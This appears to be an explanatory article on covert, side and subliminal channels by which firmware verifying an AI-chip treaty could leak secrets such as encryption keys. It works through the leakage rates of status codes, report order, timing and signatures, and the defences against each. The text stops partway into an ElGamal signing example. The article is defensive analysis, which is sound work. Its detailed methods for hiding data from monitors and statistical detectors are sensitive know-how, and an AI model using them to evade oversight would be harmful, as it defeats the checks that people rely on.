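# Covert channels in verifier-supplied chip firmware

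## Why firmware supplied by a rival worries the inspected state

A covert channel in verifier-supplied chip firmware is a hidden route by which code from one state could carry secrets out of another state's artificial intelligence (AI) data centres. Firmware is low-level code, stored in a chip or circuit board, that runs beneath the operating system. The problem arises in research on how countries might verify a treaty limiting AI development. Under such a treaty, a country would have to let a rival confirm what its AI chips are doing, and firmware on the chips could report this. The rival would want to help write that firmware, so the chips' owner would have to consider what else it might send.

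The *inspected state* is the party whose chips are checked and whose secrets are at risk. These secrets include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), training data, code, and the size and location of its data centres. The *verifier* is the party that receives the compliance reports and may also supply or influence the firmware that produces them. A *report* is the message the firmware sends to the verifier, and it should contain only the agreed compliance result and proof of its origin. In a treaty between two AI powers, each would be both inspected state and verifier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the hypothetical example of the United States and China checking each other under a bilateral agreement.

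Treaty firmware of this kind has been proposed, but no state has deployed it. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research before anyone could use them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on a literature review and 18 expert interviews and came to a similar view. They concluded that until research advances a good deal, a determined state could probably get around checks built into chips or attached to them.

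### What compliance firmware would do

One proposed task is to confirm where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its answers with a private key, a secret number that only the chip should hold. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

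Other verification tasks require deeper access to the machine. If a treaty forbade training runs above a certain size, the verifier would want evidence of what the chips had computed. Scher and Thiergart discuss a design called the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the workload the owner declared. Baker and colleagues describe a version that relies on security features inside the chip, including secure boot, which lets a chip load only approved code, and confidential computing, which isolates a running job from the rest of the machine. These features could help a chip log traces of its own activity for confidential analysis.

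The checking code sits close to the model weights and data that the inspected state most wants to protect, because an AI chip holds them in memory while it works. Baker and colleagues say on-chip checks offer the greatest transparency of the six approaches they compare, but they also warn of "severe security challenges", giving untrusted suppliers as their example.

The verifier wants to write the firmware because the inspected state, if it wrote the firmware alone, could program every chip to always report "compliant". Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification would come from well-resourced governments, so the verifier would have to take this possibility seriously. The verifier could also influence the firmware without writing all of it, by contributing a software library, specifying part of the chip's design, or holding the key that approves updates. If the chips come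 from the verifier's own industry, that influence predates the treaty.

### Two opposite questions about one device

*Certification* is the inspected state's check that the equipment reveals nothing beyond the agreed result. *Authentication* is the verifier's check that the equipment's reports are true. The distinction is familiar from nuclear arms control, where inspectors and hosts have worked on "information barriers" that output a result without revealing the measurements behind it.

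A device can pass a check for leaks and fail a check for truthfulness, or the reverse. The inspected state could certify that firmware which always sent "compliant" leaked nothing, but that firmware would be useless to the verifier. Firmware that copied all of a chip's memory to the verifier would report truthfully but reveal every secret on the chip.

Detecting tampering also conflicts with protecting the inspected state's secrets. A verifier that suspects tampering will ask for more diagnostic information, such as why a check failed, when the chip last restarted, and which version of the code it loaded. Each extra field makes cheating easier to detect but gives the firmware another place to hide a message. Custody is difficult for the same reason, because each party wants to be the last to examine the device before it runs, in case a later change invalidates its findings.

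Certification in this sense is also stricter than ordinary data protection. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access, above all theft. Even if an inspected state were satisfied that nobody could steal a model through the reports, it could still object to a single bit it had not agreed to share, if that bit revealed whether a military project was using the cluster.

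### Covert, side and subliminal channels

A *covert channel* sends information through a feature of a system that its designers never meant to carry it. Somebody has to plan it. For example, the firmware's developer might decide that a report sent on an even second stands for 0 and one sent on an odd second stands for 1.

A *side channel* is an unintended leak of information through a system's physical behaviour or timing. For example, a chip draws more power under some workloads than under others. A calculation may also take slightly longer with one secret number than with another, and an observer who takes enough precise timings can sometimes work out the number.

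A *subliminal channel* is a covert channel inside a valid cryptographic value, such as a digital signature. Many signature schemes allow a large number of valid signatures on the same message. Firmware can encode hidden bits in its choice of signature, and the signature will still pass every ordinary test.

A covert channel differs from a side channel in being deliberate, which is often impossible to tell from outside. A report may arrive late because a secret value made some calculation slow, or because the firmware was written to delay it. The distinction still matters when the inspected state chooses a remedy. Replacing a hostile author with a trusted one removes planted channels, but code written in good faith has side channels too, including code that the inspected state writes itself. A hostile author can also write a routine whose running time depends on a secret and, if anyone notices,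 call it a mistake.

### The four parts of a leak

A secret can leave through the reports only if four conditions are met. The firmware must have *access* to the secret, directly or through something that depends on it. It must also have an *encoder*, a rule that turns the secret's bits into choices. The report must have a *carrier*, a feature that can vary without making the report invalid. Finally, a *receiver* must obtain the reports and know the encoding rule.

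Suppose two status codes both describe harmless events, a brief rise in temperature and a brief delay. The firmware has access to the chip's memory and reads one bit of an encryption key stored there. Its encoder sends the temperature code for a 0 and the delay code for a 1. The carrier is the status field, where either code looks normal. The receiver knows the rule and learns one bit of the key from each report.

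Removing any one part of the channel stops the leak. If the hardware keeps the firmware away from the key, and from anything that depends on it, the firmware has nothing to encode. Without an encoder, the status field follows real temperatures and delays, so the receiver learns only about those. If the inspected state and the verifier agree on a report in which every feature follows from facts that both already know or have agreed to disclose, only one valid report is possible at any moment, and the firmware can't vary it to carry a message. Without a receiver who knows the code, nobody can decode the variation.

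Under a treaty, the inspected state has little control over the receiver, because it has promised to deliver the reports to the party that may know the code. Its defences therefore have to target access, the encoder or the carrier.

Partly blocking a covert channel slows the leak without stopping it. If the inspected state blocks 99 per cent of a carrier's capacity, the same secret can still leak through the remaining one per cent, but it takes a hundred times as long. Whether this protects the state well enough depends on how large the secret is and how long the firmware stays in service.

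### How many bits a secret takes

An illustrative case helps with the arithmetic. Imagine a cluster of 64 AI chips under a treaty. Each chip sends one signed report an hour, and each report has five fields:

- the chip's number;
- a counter that rises by one with every report;
- the verdict, compliant or not;
- one of 16 status codes;
- a digital signature over the other fields.

The cluster sends 64 reports an hour, or about 560,000 a year. The inspected state can predict each report's chip number and counter exactly, and it has agreed to disclose the verdict. The status code and signature are harder for it to check because they depend on events and calculations inside the chip.

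In information theory, the size of a secret is the number of bits needed to single it out from the alternatives. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number. A secret with *N* equally likely values therefore takes log₂ *N* bits, rounded up. A chip count of up to about a million takes 20 bits. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so 29 bits can identify any one of them.

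The table assumes that each report carries one hidden bit. It also assumes that every chip can reach the same secret and that the chips divide up its bits, with each chip's number determining which ones it sends.

| Secret | Size in bits | One chip | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular fact is true | 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Number of chips, up to about a million | 20 | 20 hours | 1 hour |
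| Location, to one square kilometre | 29 | 29 hours | 1 hour |
| Encryption key | 256 | 10 days 16 hours | 4 hours |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | about 900 million years | about 14 million years |

This channel is too slow to leak model weights, even under much more generous assumptions. If every report carried a thousand hidden bits, the 64 chips would still need about 14,000 years to send a terabyte. Baker and colleagues consider larger installations, with thousands of chips running for months. Ten thousand chips sending one bit per report would need about 90,000 years to send the same amount.

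Small secrets don't have this protection, and a rival that already knows part of one needs to extract even less. For example, a verifier that has used satellite images to narrow a hidden project's location to eight possible sites needs three more bits to identify the right one.

Encryption keys are a particular concern because a key is short but may protect a very large amount of data. Suppose the verifier's intelligence service has copied an encrypted backup of the model weights, or has recorded encrypted traffic on a cable between two data centres. Once the reports have delivered the 256-bit key, the service can decrypt the terabyte it already holds, so the covert channel does not need to carry the weights themselves.

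A leaked key can decrypt a recording only if the recording exists, the key matches it, and the firmware can access the key. Many modern communication protocols create a fresh key for every session and then discard it, so a stolen session key decrypts only one session, while a long-lived key for stored data decrypts far more. Frequent key changes reduce how much data each key can decrypt, but the firmware could keep a copy of an old key and continue sending it after the owner has retired it, and that key would still decrypt the old recording. A partial leak can also do damage. If 200 of a key's 256 bits leak, the receiver has 2⁵⁶ possibilities left to try, which a well-funded government could search.

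Scher and Thiergart worry that an inspected state might extract a chip's signing key and lie about where the chip is. A verifier that obtained the key could also sign a false report of a violation, and the inspected state would have trouble disowning the report.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

China has already raised a version of this worry about American chips that its companies buy commercially, outside any treaty. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip sold to Chinese customers. It asked the company for explanations and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In an English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator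 asked about "vulnerabilities and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal controls that someone has deliberately put there, whereas a vulnerability may be accidental.

The regulator offered little evidence in public. As quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), it asserted that serious security issues with Nvidia's chips "have been exposed". It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Even if the experts were right, that would show that Nvidia could build such functions, not that the H20 contains them. Of the two alleged functions, only tracking counts as a leak in the sense used above, because it sends information out of the country, while remote shutdown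 brings a command in.

In its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contain any of these. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the user controls, such as a telephone's "find my phone" function. These arguments explain why Nvidia would be unwise to plant a backdoor, but the post contains no design documents or test results that a foreign regulator could use to confirm that there is none. China had asked for proof that the chips had no backdoor, and an inspected state would need the same proof for treaty firmware.

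Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had sent firms notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. Chinese regulators were still concerned about the security of Nvidia's chips in July 2026, when The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that parts of the Chinese defence sector wanted to buy products containing them anyway. By late 2026 fewer chips were at issue, because Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200 chips, the most advanced that Washington allowed into China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

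American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced chips from being smuggled to China. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that they could do it. He added that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

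By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). People who spoke to Eastland said the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final package. The act was close to becoming law, but Congress still had to pass the package.

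Nvidia has moved in the same direction. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects operating data through read-only access and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers know the program is there and can read its source code, so it is not evidence of a secret function in the H20. But Nvidia's denial had contrasted optional software with hardwired controls, and this software is no longer optional for these customers. Customers also could not learn anything about the firmware underneath the program by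 reading its source code.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the Chip Security Act would let the American government locate a chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. Such a rule would come much closer to the remote control that the Chinese regulator claimed to fear.

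## Error codes, report order and report timing as carriers

Even if the firmware on the 64-chip cluster never touches the verdict or the signature, it can choose which status code to send, in what order to send a batch of reports, and exactly when to send each one. In each case, if the firmware can pick freely among *n* options that the receiver can tell apart, each pick carries at most log₂ *n* bits. The hard part is finding out how large *n* is and how freely the firmware can choose.

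### Error codes

One of the 16 status codes means normal operation, and the other 15 indicate different faults. Firmware that can choose freely among all 16 can send log₂ 16 = 4 bits per report. At that rate, the 64 chips would together send a 256-bit encryption key in one hour.

Security researchers have known for decades that error conditions can leak information. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that the core of an experimental secure operating system satisfied a standard set of access rules. The system's designer then explained that a program handling secrets could still signal to a program barred from them, without either one breaking those rules. The first program would use up the disk quota, and the second would notice that no space was left.

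Four bits per report would be easy to notice, because 15 reports out of every 16 would announce a fault. To stay hidden, the firmware has to keep to a fault rate that the inspected state finds believable. Suppose its engineers tolerate faults in 1 per cent of reports, and the firmware uses the 15 fault codes equally often. The information in each report is then its entropy, a measure that weights each possible code by its probability:

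H = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 + 0.01 log₂ 15 ≈ 0.12 bits

The receiver learns about 0.08 bits from whether a report shows a fault (the first two terms) and about 0.04 bits from which fault the report names (the last term). The cluster sends 1,536 reports a day, so the channel carries about 184 bits a day, and sending a 256-bit key takes 33 hours instead of one.

That is roughly one bit every eight minutes, which older standards would have treated as negligible. Millen notes that the Orange Book, the American defence department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high rate of leakage because many terminals then ran at that speed. He also asked how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret at one bit per second, and the answer is under nine minutes. The status codes are almost 500 times slower than that, but they still leak a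 256-bit key in a day and a half.

Genuine faults reduce the rate further because they act as noise. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, defined the capacity of a covert channel as the most information, on average, that one observation can give the receiver about the sender's input:

C = max [H(Y) − H(Y|X)]

Here X is what the sender puts in and Y is what the receiver sees. H(Y) is the receiver's uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew X. The maximum is over all probability distributions the sender could use for X.

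Millen analyzed a machine with a single bit that any user can flip. If only the sender flips it, each reading gives the receiver one bit of information. If other users flip it unpredictably half the time, the receiver learns nothing. If they flip it one time in ten, each reading gives about 0.53 bits.

In the cluster, real overheating interferes with the channel as the other users do. When the message requires a "normal" code from a chip that really is too hot, the firmware must either lose a bit of the message or conceal the fault. Concealment is safe only if nobody checks the chip's temperature independently. An inspected state with its own temperature sensors could compare their readings with the codes, and a heat fault reported from a cool chip, or no fault reported from a hot one, would expose the firmware.

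### A budget for faults

A *fault budget* is an agreed limit on how many faults the firmware may report in a given period before people investigate. It reduces the number of patterns the firmware can produce. If the cluster may report at most three faults a day, and the reports don't identify the kind of fault, there are about 604 million ways to place those faults among the day's 1,536 reports. Log₂ of that number is about 29, so the day's codes can carry at most 29 bits.

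The table compares this rule with looser and tighter ones. The rows that give a percentage assume that faults occur at that average rate.

| Rule for status codes | Bits per day | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of 16 codes | 6,144 | 1 hour |
| 1% faults, 15 fault codes | 184 | 33 hours |
| 1% faults, one fault code | 124 | 50 hours |
| At most three faults a day, one fault code | 29 | 9 days |
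| At most three faults a month, one fault code | 1.5 | 6 months |

Merging all the fault codes into one removes only about a third of the leak, because the receiver learns more from which report contains a fault than from the type of fault. Limiting the number of faults removes much more of the leak.

A budget is workable only if honest hardware can stay within it. At a true fault rate of 1 per cent, the cluster would have about 15 genuine faults a day and would use up a budget of three within hours. Serious failures are much rarer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's figures from training Llama 3. At that rate, 64 chips would suffer about one failure a month, so a monthly budget of three would be realistic for breakdowns but too tight if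 the firmware also had to report every brief rise in temperature.

Engineers can't tell from a single fault code whether to replace a fan, reinstall software or suspect tampering. The inspected state can keep the detailed code for its own engineers in a log that never leaves the building. The verifier is worse off because it sees only the single code and can't tell an overheating chip from one that has failed an integrity check, though only the failed check suggests cheating.

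Reporting which of 15 faults occurred adds 3.9 bits to the covert channel each time. At three faults a month, the full set of codes adds fewer than 12 bits a month. At a 1 per cent fault rate, it adds about 60 bits a day. An inspected state that has secured a low limit on the number of faults can therefore let the verifier see what kind they are with little extra risk of a leak.

Numerical diagnostics are harder to justify. A temperature reported in tenths of a degree over a 20-degree range can take 200 values, so it could carry up to 7.6 bits in every report, even when nothing has gone wrong. Cankaya and colleagues list temperatures, fan speeds, power-supply readings and precise timestamps among the data that an outsider cannot verify, and they rely on the agreement's rules to limit how much of this data may leave a data centre. Reporting the temperature only as "normal" or "high" would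 make it a status code, which a fault budget can cover.

### The order of a batch

When the cluster's 64 hourly reports leave together, they can be sent in 64! (64 × 63 × … × 1) different orders, so the choice of order can carry log₂ 64!, or about 296 bits. That is more than enough for one batch to carry a 256-bit key without changing the text of any report, so every signature stays valid and every status code can read "normal".

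Checking whether reports look plausible does little to help the inspected state detect a message hidden in their order. An excess of faults looks suspicious, but no order looks wrong unless the agreement specifies one or the firmware normally follows one.

Using report order as a carrier requires more control than using status codes. Some component, such as a gateway server, a network card or a controller that manages the chips, has to hold the whole batch and choose the order in which to release the reports. Firmware that runs on a single AI chip controls only its own report. If the component can hold only eight reports at a time, it can arrange each group in 8! ways, which encodes about 15 bits, and the eight groups together carry about 122 bits an hour. The network may also shuffle reports, which adds noise.

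A fixed order removes the channel. If the agreement requires reports to leave in order of chip number, only one order is valid, so the order carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The inspected state can sort the reports on its own equipment after the firmware has signed them, since each report contains its chip number and sorting changes nothing that the signature covers. It must sort them before they leave, because otherwise the verifier would see the original order.

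*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes the same kind of remedy inside a computer. Programs that can claim and release shared memory on demand can use this ability to signal to one another. Designers can remove the channel by changing the specification so that each program's share of the memory is fixed in advance.

If the firmware could skip reports freely, the pattern of gaps in a batch of 64 could carry up to 64 bits, one for each report sent or skipped. The inspected state can prevent this by putting a standard placeholder in each gap and counting it against the fault budget.

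### The moment of sending

If each chip may send its hourly report at any point in a ten-second window, and the receiver can distinguish times a tenth of a second apart, the firmware has 100 send times to choose from. The timing of each report can then carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the cluster could send about 425 bits an hour this way. The 296 bits from report order can't be added to this total, because the arrival times already show the order.

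Clocks and networks vary in their timing, and this variation, called *jitter*, makes neighbouring moments harder to tell apart. If a report can arrive up to half a second earlier or later than the firmware intended, the moments must be a full second apart for the receiver to distinguish them reliably. Only ten then fit into the window, so each report carries 3.3 bits. If the error grows to two and a half seconds either way, only two moments fit and each report carries one bit.

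Deliberately adding jitter is therefore a weak defence. Making the timing ten times less precise removes only 3.3 bits per report, and a receiver can recover some of that if the firmware repeats its message. With a hundred repetitions and independent errors, averaging the arrival times reduces the random error to about a tenth. Millen's review describes several defences of this kind, including "fuzzy time", which makes a computer's clock slightly and randomly wrong, and random delays in the acknowledgements that one system returns to another. These defences slow a timing channel, but a fixed release time can close it, at least down to the precision of the equipment that releases the reports. If the inspected state holds all 64 reports until the window ends and then sends them in order at a set rate, their arrival times no longer reveal when the firmware finished each one.

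An hourly compliance report can be delayed by ten seconds without harm, but a reply to the location check described earlier can't, because the check works by measuring the reply's delay. If the verifier tolerates an uncertainty of 150 kilometres, the firmware can vary the timing of its reply within a thousandth of a second. A receiver able to distinguish millionths of a second could tell apart 1,000 reply times, so each reply could carry about 10 bits. The inspected state could round the delays up to a few agreed steps, which would make the location less precise, or limit how many location checks the verifier may run.

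### Timing leaks that nobody planted

Timing can leak information from nuclear inspection equipment even if nobody designed the equipment to leak. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, listed the checks that the owner of a sensitive item should make before letting inspection equipment measure it. One was to look for side channels, such as a short counting time, which would indicate a stronger radioactive source.

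A radiation detector builds up its measurement one particle at a time, and a sensible engineer might well stop the count as soon as the result is reliable enough. Suppose that takes 10,000 counts. A source that produces 1,000 counts a second takes ten seconds, and one that produces 2,000 takes five. The display may show only "pass" or "fail", but an inspector with a stopwatch learns how strong the source is.

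Compliance firmware could leak information through the timing of its reports. A check that reads all the memory in use would take longer on a chip holding a larger model, so the report's arrival time would give a rough indication of the model's size.

An accidental timing leak always reveals the same fact. Repeated reports let the verifier measure the model's size more precisely, but they never reveal an encryption key that has no effect on the running time. Firmware that deliberately varies its timing can send any secret it can reach, piece by piece. Shah, Molina and Blaze demonstrated this technique in 2006 with the JitterBug, a small device that captured passwords as someone typed them and leaked them over the internet by slightly delaying keystrokes. The device needed no network connection of its own and did not have to compromise the computer, because the delays altered the timing of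 the computer's ordinary network traffic.

Both kinds of leak can be treated the same way. In Tolk's example, the owner could require every measurement to last as long as the weakest permitted source needs. For compliance firmware, the inspected state could set the release time late enough for the slowest legitimate check to finish. The state would not need to find out whether an odd delay came from carelessness or malice.

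### A timing channel measured on a real network

Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014), in *PHY Covert Channels*, showed how fast a timing channel can run when the sender controls network hardware directly. Their channel, Chupja, made the gap between packets slightly longer than usual to send a 1 and slightly shorter to send a 0. It carried 81 kilobits per second across nine routing hops and thousands of miles on the National LambdaRail, an American research network, and the receiver misread fewer than one bit in ten.

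The channel was fast because the visible traffic, at one gigabit per second, contained about 81,000 packets every second, and each packet carried one hidden bit. At 64 reports an hour, the same method would yield 64 bits an hour. The treaty cluster's slow schedule is therefore a defence, but it also leaves room for much longer and more varied delays, so a ten-second window can carry 6.6 bits per report.

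The experiment also shows how jitter affects the channel. *PHY Covert Channels* (Weatherspoon, Lee and Wang, 2016), a later talk on the same channel, gives the error rate on the long route for different changes in the gap. If errors are independent and equally likely for 0s and 1s, Millen's capacity formula can be used to calculate from those rates the most information each packet could carry with ideal error correction.

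| Change in the gap (nanoseconds) | Bits misread | Most each packet can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 205 | 36.7% | 0.05 bits |
| 410 | 39.1% | 0.03 bits |
| 819 | 28.1% | 0.14 bits |
| 1,638 | 8.9% | 0.57 bits |
| 3,277 | 1.3% | 0.90 bits |

At the smallest timing changes, the receiver did little better than guessing. At 1,638 nanoseconds, the setting behind the 81-kilobit result, ideal error correction would leave about 46 kilobits per second of reliable data, which is still enough to send a 256-bit key in about six milliseconds.

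Lee and colleagues said that timing changes of less than a microsecond were undetectable to software on the computers at either end. Ordinary programs see a packet only after the network card has processed it, and their timing is too coarse to register the shift. Firmware in a network card works below that level. An inspected state that used an ordinary server to record when reports arrived could therefore miss a channel that the verifier's specialised receiver could read.

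### What statistical detectors catch and miss

A crude timing channel leaves a visible pattern. If a sender uses one delay for 0 and another for 1, a chart of the gaps between packets shows two sharp peaks instead of the broad spread of normal traffic. *Hiding the Trees in the Forest* (2026) groups established detection methods by whether they examine the shape of the distribution of gaps, its regularity over time, or its entropy (how unpredictable the gaps are). Newer detectors feed several such statistics to machine-learning systems. The paper describes one that combines five measures with a deep neural network, and another that looks for outliers without labelled examples and was tested on seven timing channels. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2025) cites a detector that uses image processing.

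The same approach works on status codes. At a genuine fault rate of 1 per cent, the cluster would report about 15 faults a day, and the daily count would usually stay between 7 and 23. Firmware that doubled the rate to send its message faster would stand out within a day or two.

A sender that imitates normal behaviour is hard to detect. Katzenbeisser and his co-authors designed a timing channel whose delays closely follow the statistics of regular traffic. The sender can make the channel harder to detect by accepting less resistance to noise, or the reverse. The 184-bit figure for status codes is for firmware that already imitates normal behaviour by never exceeding the expected fault rate. If the firmware also encrypts its message with a key that the receiver knows, the hidden bits look random, and so does the pattern of faults.

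A statistical detector also needs a sample of innocent traffic for comparison. Network operators can usually record some, but the inspected state may never have seen a report that the verifier's firmware did not produce. If the firmware has leaked since its first day, every sample from it may include the leak. The inspected state could estimate the correct fault rate from its own sensors, or write a second version of the firmware and compare the two, but neither method gives it an independent standard for delays that depend on the details of the verifier's code. A detector that finds nothing therefore can't show that the firmware is free of leaks, although an alarm would be good reason to stop the reports and investigate.

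### Estimates for an AI data centre

Cankaya and colleagues applied the same kind of arithmetic to a whole data centre. They propose passing all of its traffic through a gateway, so that the verifier can later check the traffic against the work the owner declared. They assume that the inspected state secretly runs forbidden computations and tries to smuggle the results out through traffic the verifier is watching. The figures below are calculated from assumed traffic, and the gateway still needs testing.

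Their gateway collects outgoing packets for ten milliseconds and then releases them on a fixed schedule. This hides the gaps between packets within each window but not the number of packets. On a link of 100 gigabits per second with packets of about 200 bytes, a window holds up to 625,000 packets, so the packet count can carry about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000). At 100 windows a second, that is about 1,900 bits per second.

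They think order can carry much more information. The inspected state controls every connection leaving the data centre, so it can choose how to interleave packets from different connections, and the number of possible arrangements grows as fast as it does for the 64 reports. They propose fixing the number of packets each connection sends per window and putting the connections in a set order. The inspected state could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which is far slower.

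The remaining estimate concerns faked failures, in which an AI system breaks off an answer to a customer and blames a hardware fault. If the answer could have run to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), the breaking point can carry about 13 bits (log₂ 8,000). Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, so an inspected state that kept to that number could leak about one kilobit a day. Their calculation includes only the point at which each answer breaks off. A receiver who could also see which of the day's answers broke off would learn more, just as the position of a fault carried most of the information in the status codes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious failure rates and, if necessary, adding fake failures that an outsider can't tell from real ones.

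The same formulas apply when the verifier's firmware leaks the data, but the numbers differ. The firmware sends 64 short reports an hour and does not control the data centre's customer traffic unless it also runs in the network equipment. Because each chip sends one report an hour, the firmware can vary the packet count only by omitting reports. A compliance report has no long answer to interrupt, so the firmware would instead encode data in which chip reports a fault and in which hour. The choice between no fault and one fault in any of a day's 1,536 reports carries 10.6 bits, close to the 13 bits that Cankaya and colleagues calculated for a broken answer.

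Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. They worry less about very slow channels because the useful results of a large computation are usually far too big to send through them. A slow channel matters more when a verifier wants keys, because one kilobit a day is enough to leak nearly four 256-bit keys.

The design guards against a leak by the verifier at one point. The verifier relies on a processor in the gateway to compute short fingerprints of the traffic and send them out, and that processor could signal through the timing of its messages or through subtle changes in the light on the optical fibre. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls this path "precarious" if the verifier alone controls the processor. The design therefore has the inspected state re-time the fingerprints before they leave.

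The inspected state can detect faked failures more easily than the verifier because it owns the chip and can send an engineer to examine it. A real failure and a faked one look the same from outside, which is why Cankaya and colleagues have to rely on failure rates. A few unexplained faults that leave no trace in the hardware would be grounds for suspending the firmware, and a low fault budget would keep the number of engineer visits manageable.

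## Signatures and random numbers as carriers

The signature is the one field in each report from the 64-chip cluster that can still carry a message when the order and release times are fixed and fault codes are limited. In many signature schemes, the signer draws a fresh random number, called a *nonce*, for each signature, and each nonce gives a different valid signature on the same report. Nonces are commonly about 256 bits long, so one signature has room for a 256-bit encryption key.

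### The missile shell game

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered subliminal channels while working on treaty verification. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates the problem to 1978, when the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the plan. Trucks would move 100 missiles around at random, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station, but ten more bits in the message would be enough to identify the silo.

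Simmons also wrote a longer account, which Klaus Schmeh summarised on ScienceBlogs in 2018. In this version, the experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware but not the cryptography. Simmons saw that the Soviet-built cryptographic module could encode a missile's location in its answers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly accepted that this worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The United States never adopted the shell game, and Simmons blamed the cost.

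The story comes largely from Simmons's own memory. He wrote the longer account about 20 years after the events, from notes he no longer fully understood, and Schmeh could not tell from it how the original leak worked. One of Schmeh's readers also objected that the SALT II arms treaty required no cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the later MX missile. The objection applies more to the retelling, in which SALT II limits the Minuteman force to 100, than to Simmons's 1998 summary, which mentions only a plan under consideration. The mathematics does not depend on this history, because Simmons published it and other cryptographers have checked and extended it.

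### Spare bits in an authenticator

Simmons (1985) begins *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* by noting that a message of *m* bits with *r* bits of authentication needs at least *m* + *r* bits. The receiver knows in advance what the *r* extra bits should look like and rejects any message that lacks them. In his example, the sender appends 16 zeros to a 48-bit message before encrypting it. Someone who sends a random 64-bit block without knowing the key has one chance in 65,536 of producing an acceptable message.

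A dishonest sender can divert some of those extra bits. If it uses six of the 16 for a hidden message, only ten are left for authentication, and a forger's chance of success rises to one in 1,024. Simmons showed that the host, his name for the country where the equipment stands, might not notice. The host decrypts each message with a key it holds and checks that the result is exactly what it expected. But the sender could secretly have two encryption keys that produce different ciphertexts, both of which decrypt to the same correct message. It would use one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host would find nothing hidden in the decrypted message, because the hidden bit lies in the choice of ciphertext.

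Digital signatures made this practical. In both schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message was about three times as long as the message alone. One third was the message, one third provided authentication, and the last third was unused, so it could carry a hidden message without making forgery any easier. A codebreaker defeated one of the schemes soon afterwards, but several signature schemes in use today derive from the other, ElGamal.

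Simmons later extended the point to any redundant information, including error-correcting codes. For example, if a code lets the receiver repair one wrong bit, the sender can flip a bit and use its position as a message. The inspected state can remove that channel by repairing the error and re-encoding the report, but it cannot redo a signature without the signing key.

### A message in the nonce

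In the ElGamal scheme, everyone knows a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. The signer keeps a secret signing key *x* and publishes *y* = *g*ˣ mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. The scheme treats the report as a number *M*. To sign it, the chip takes these steps:

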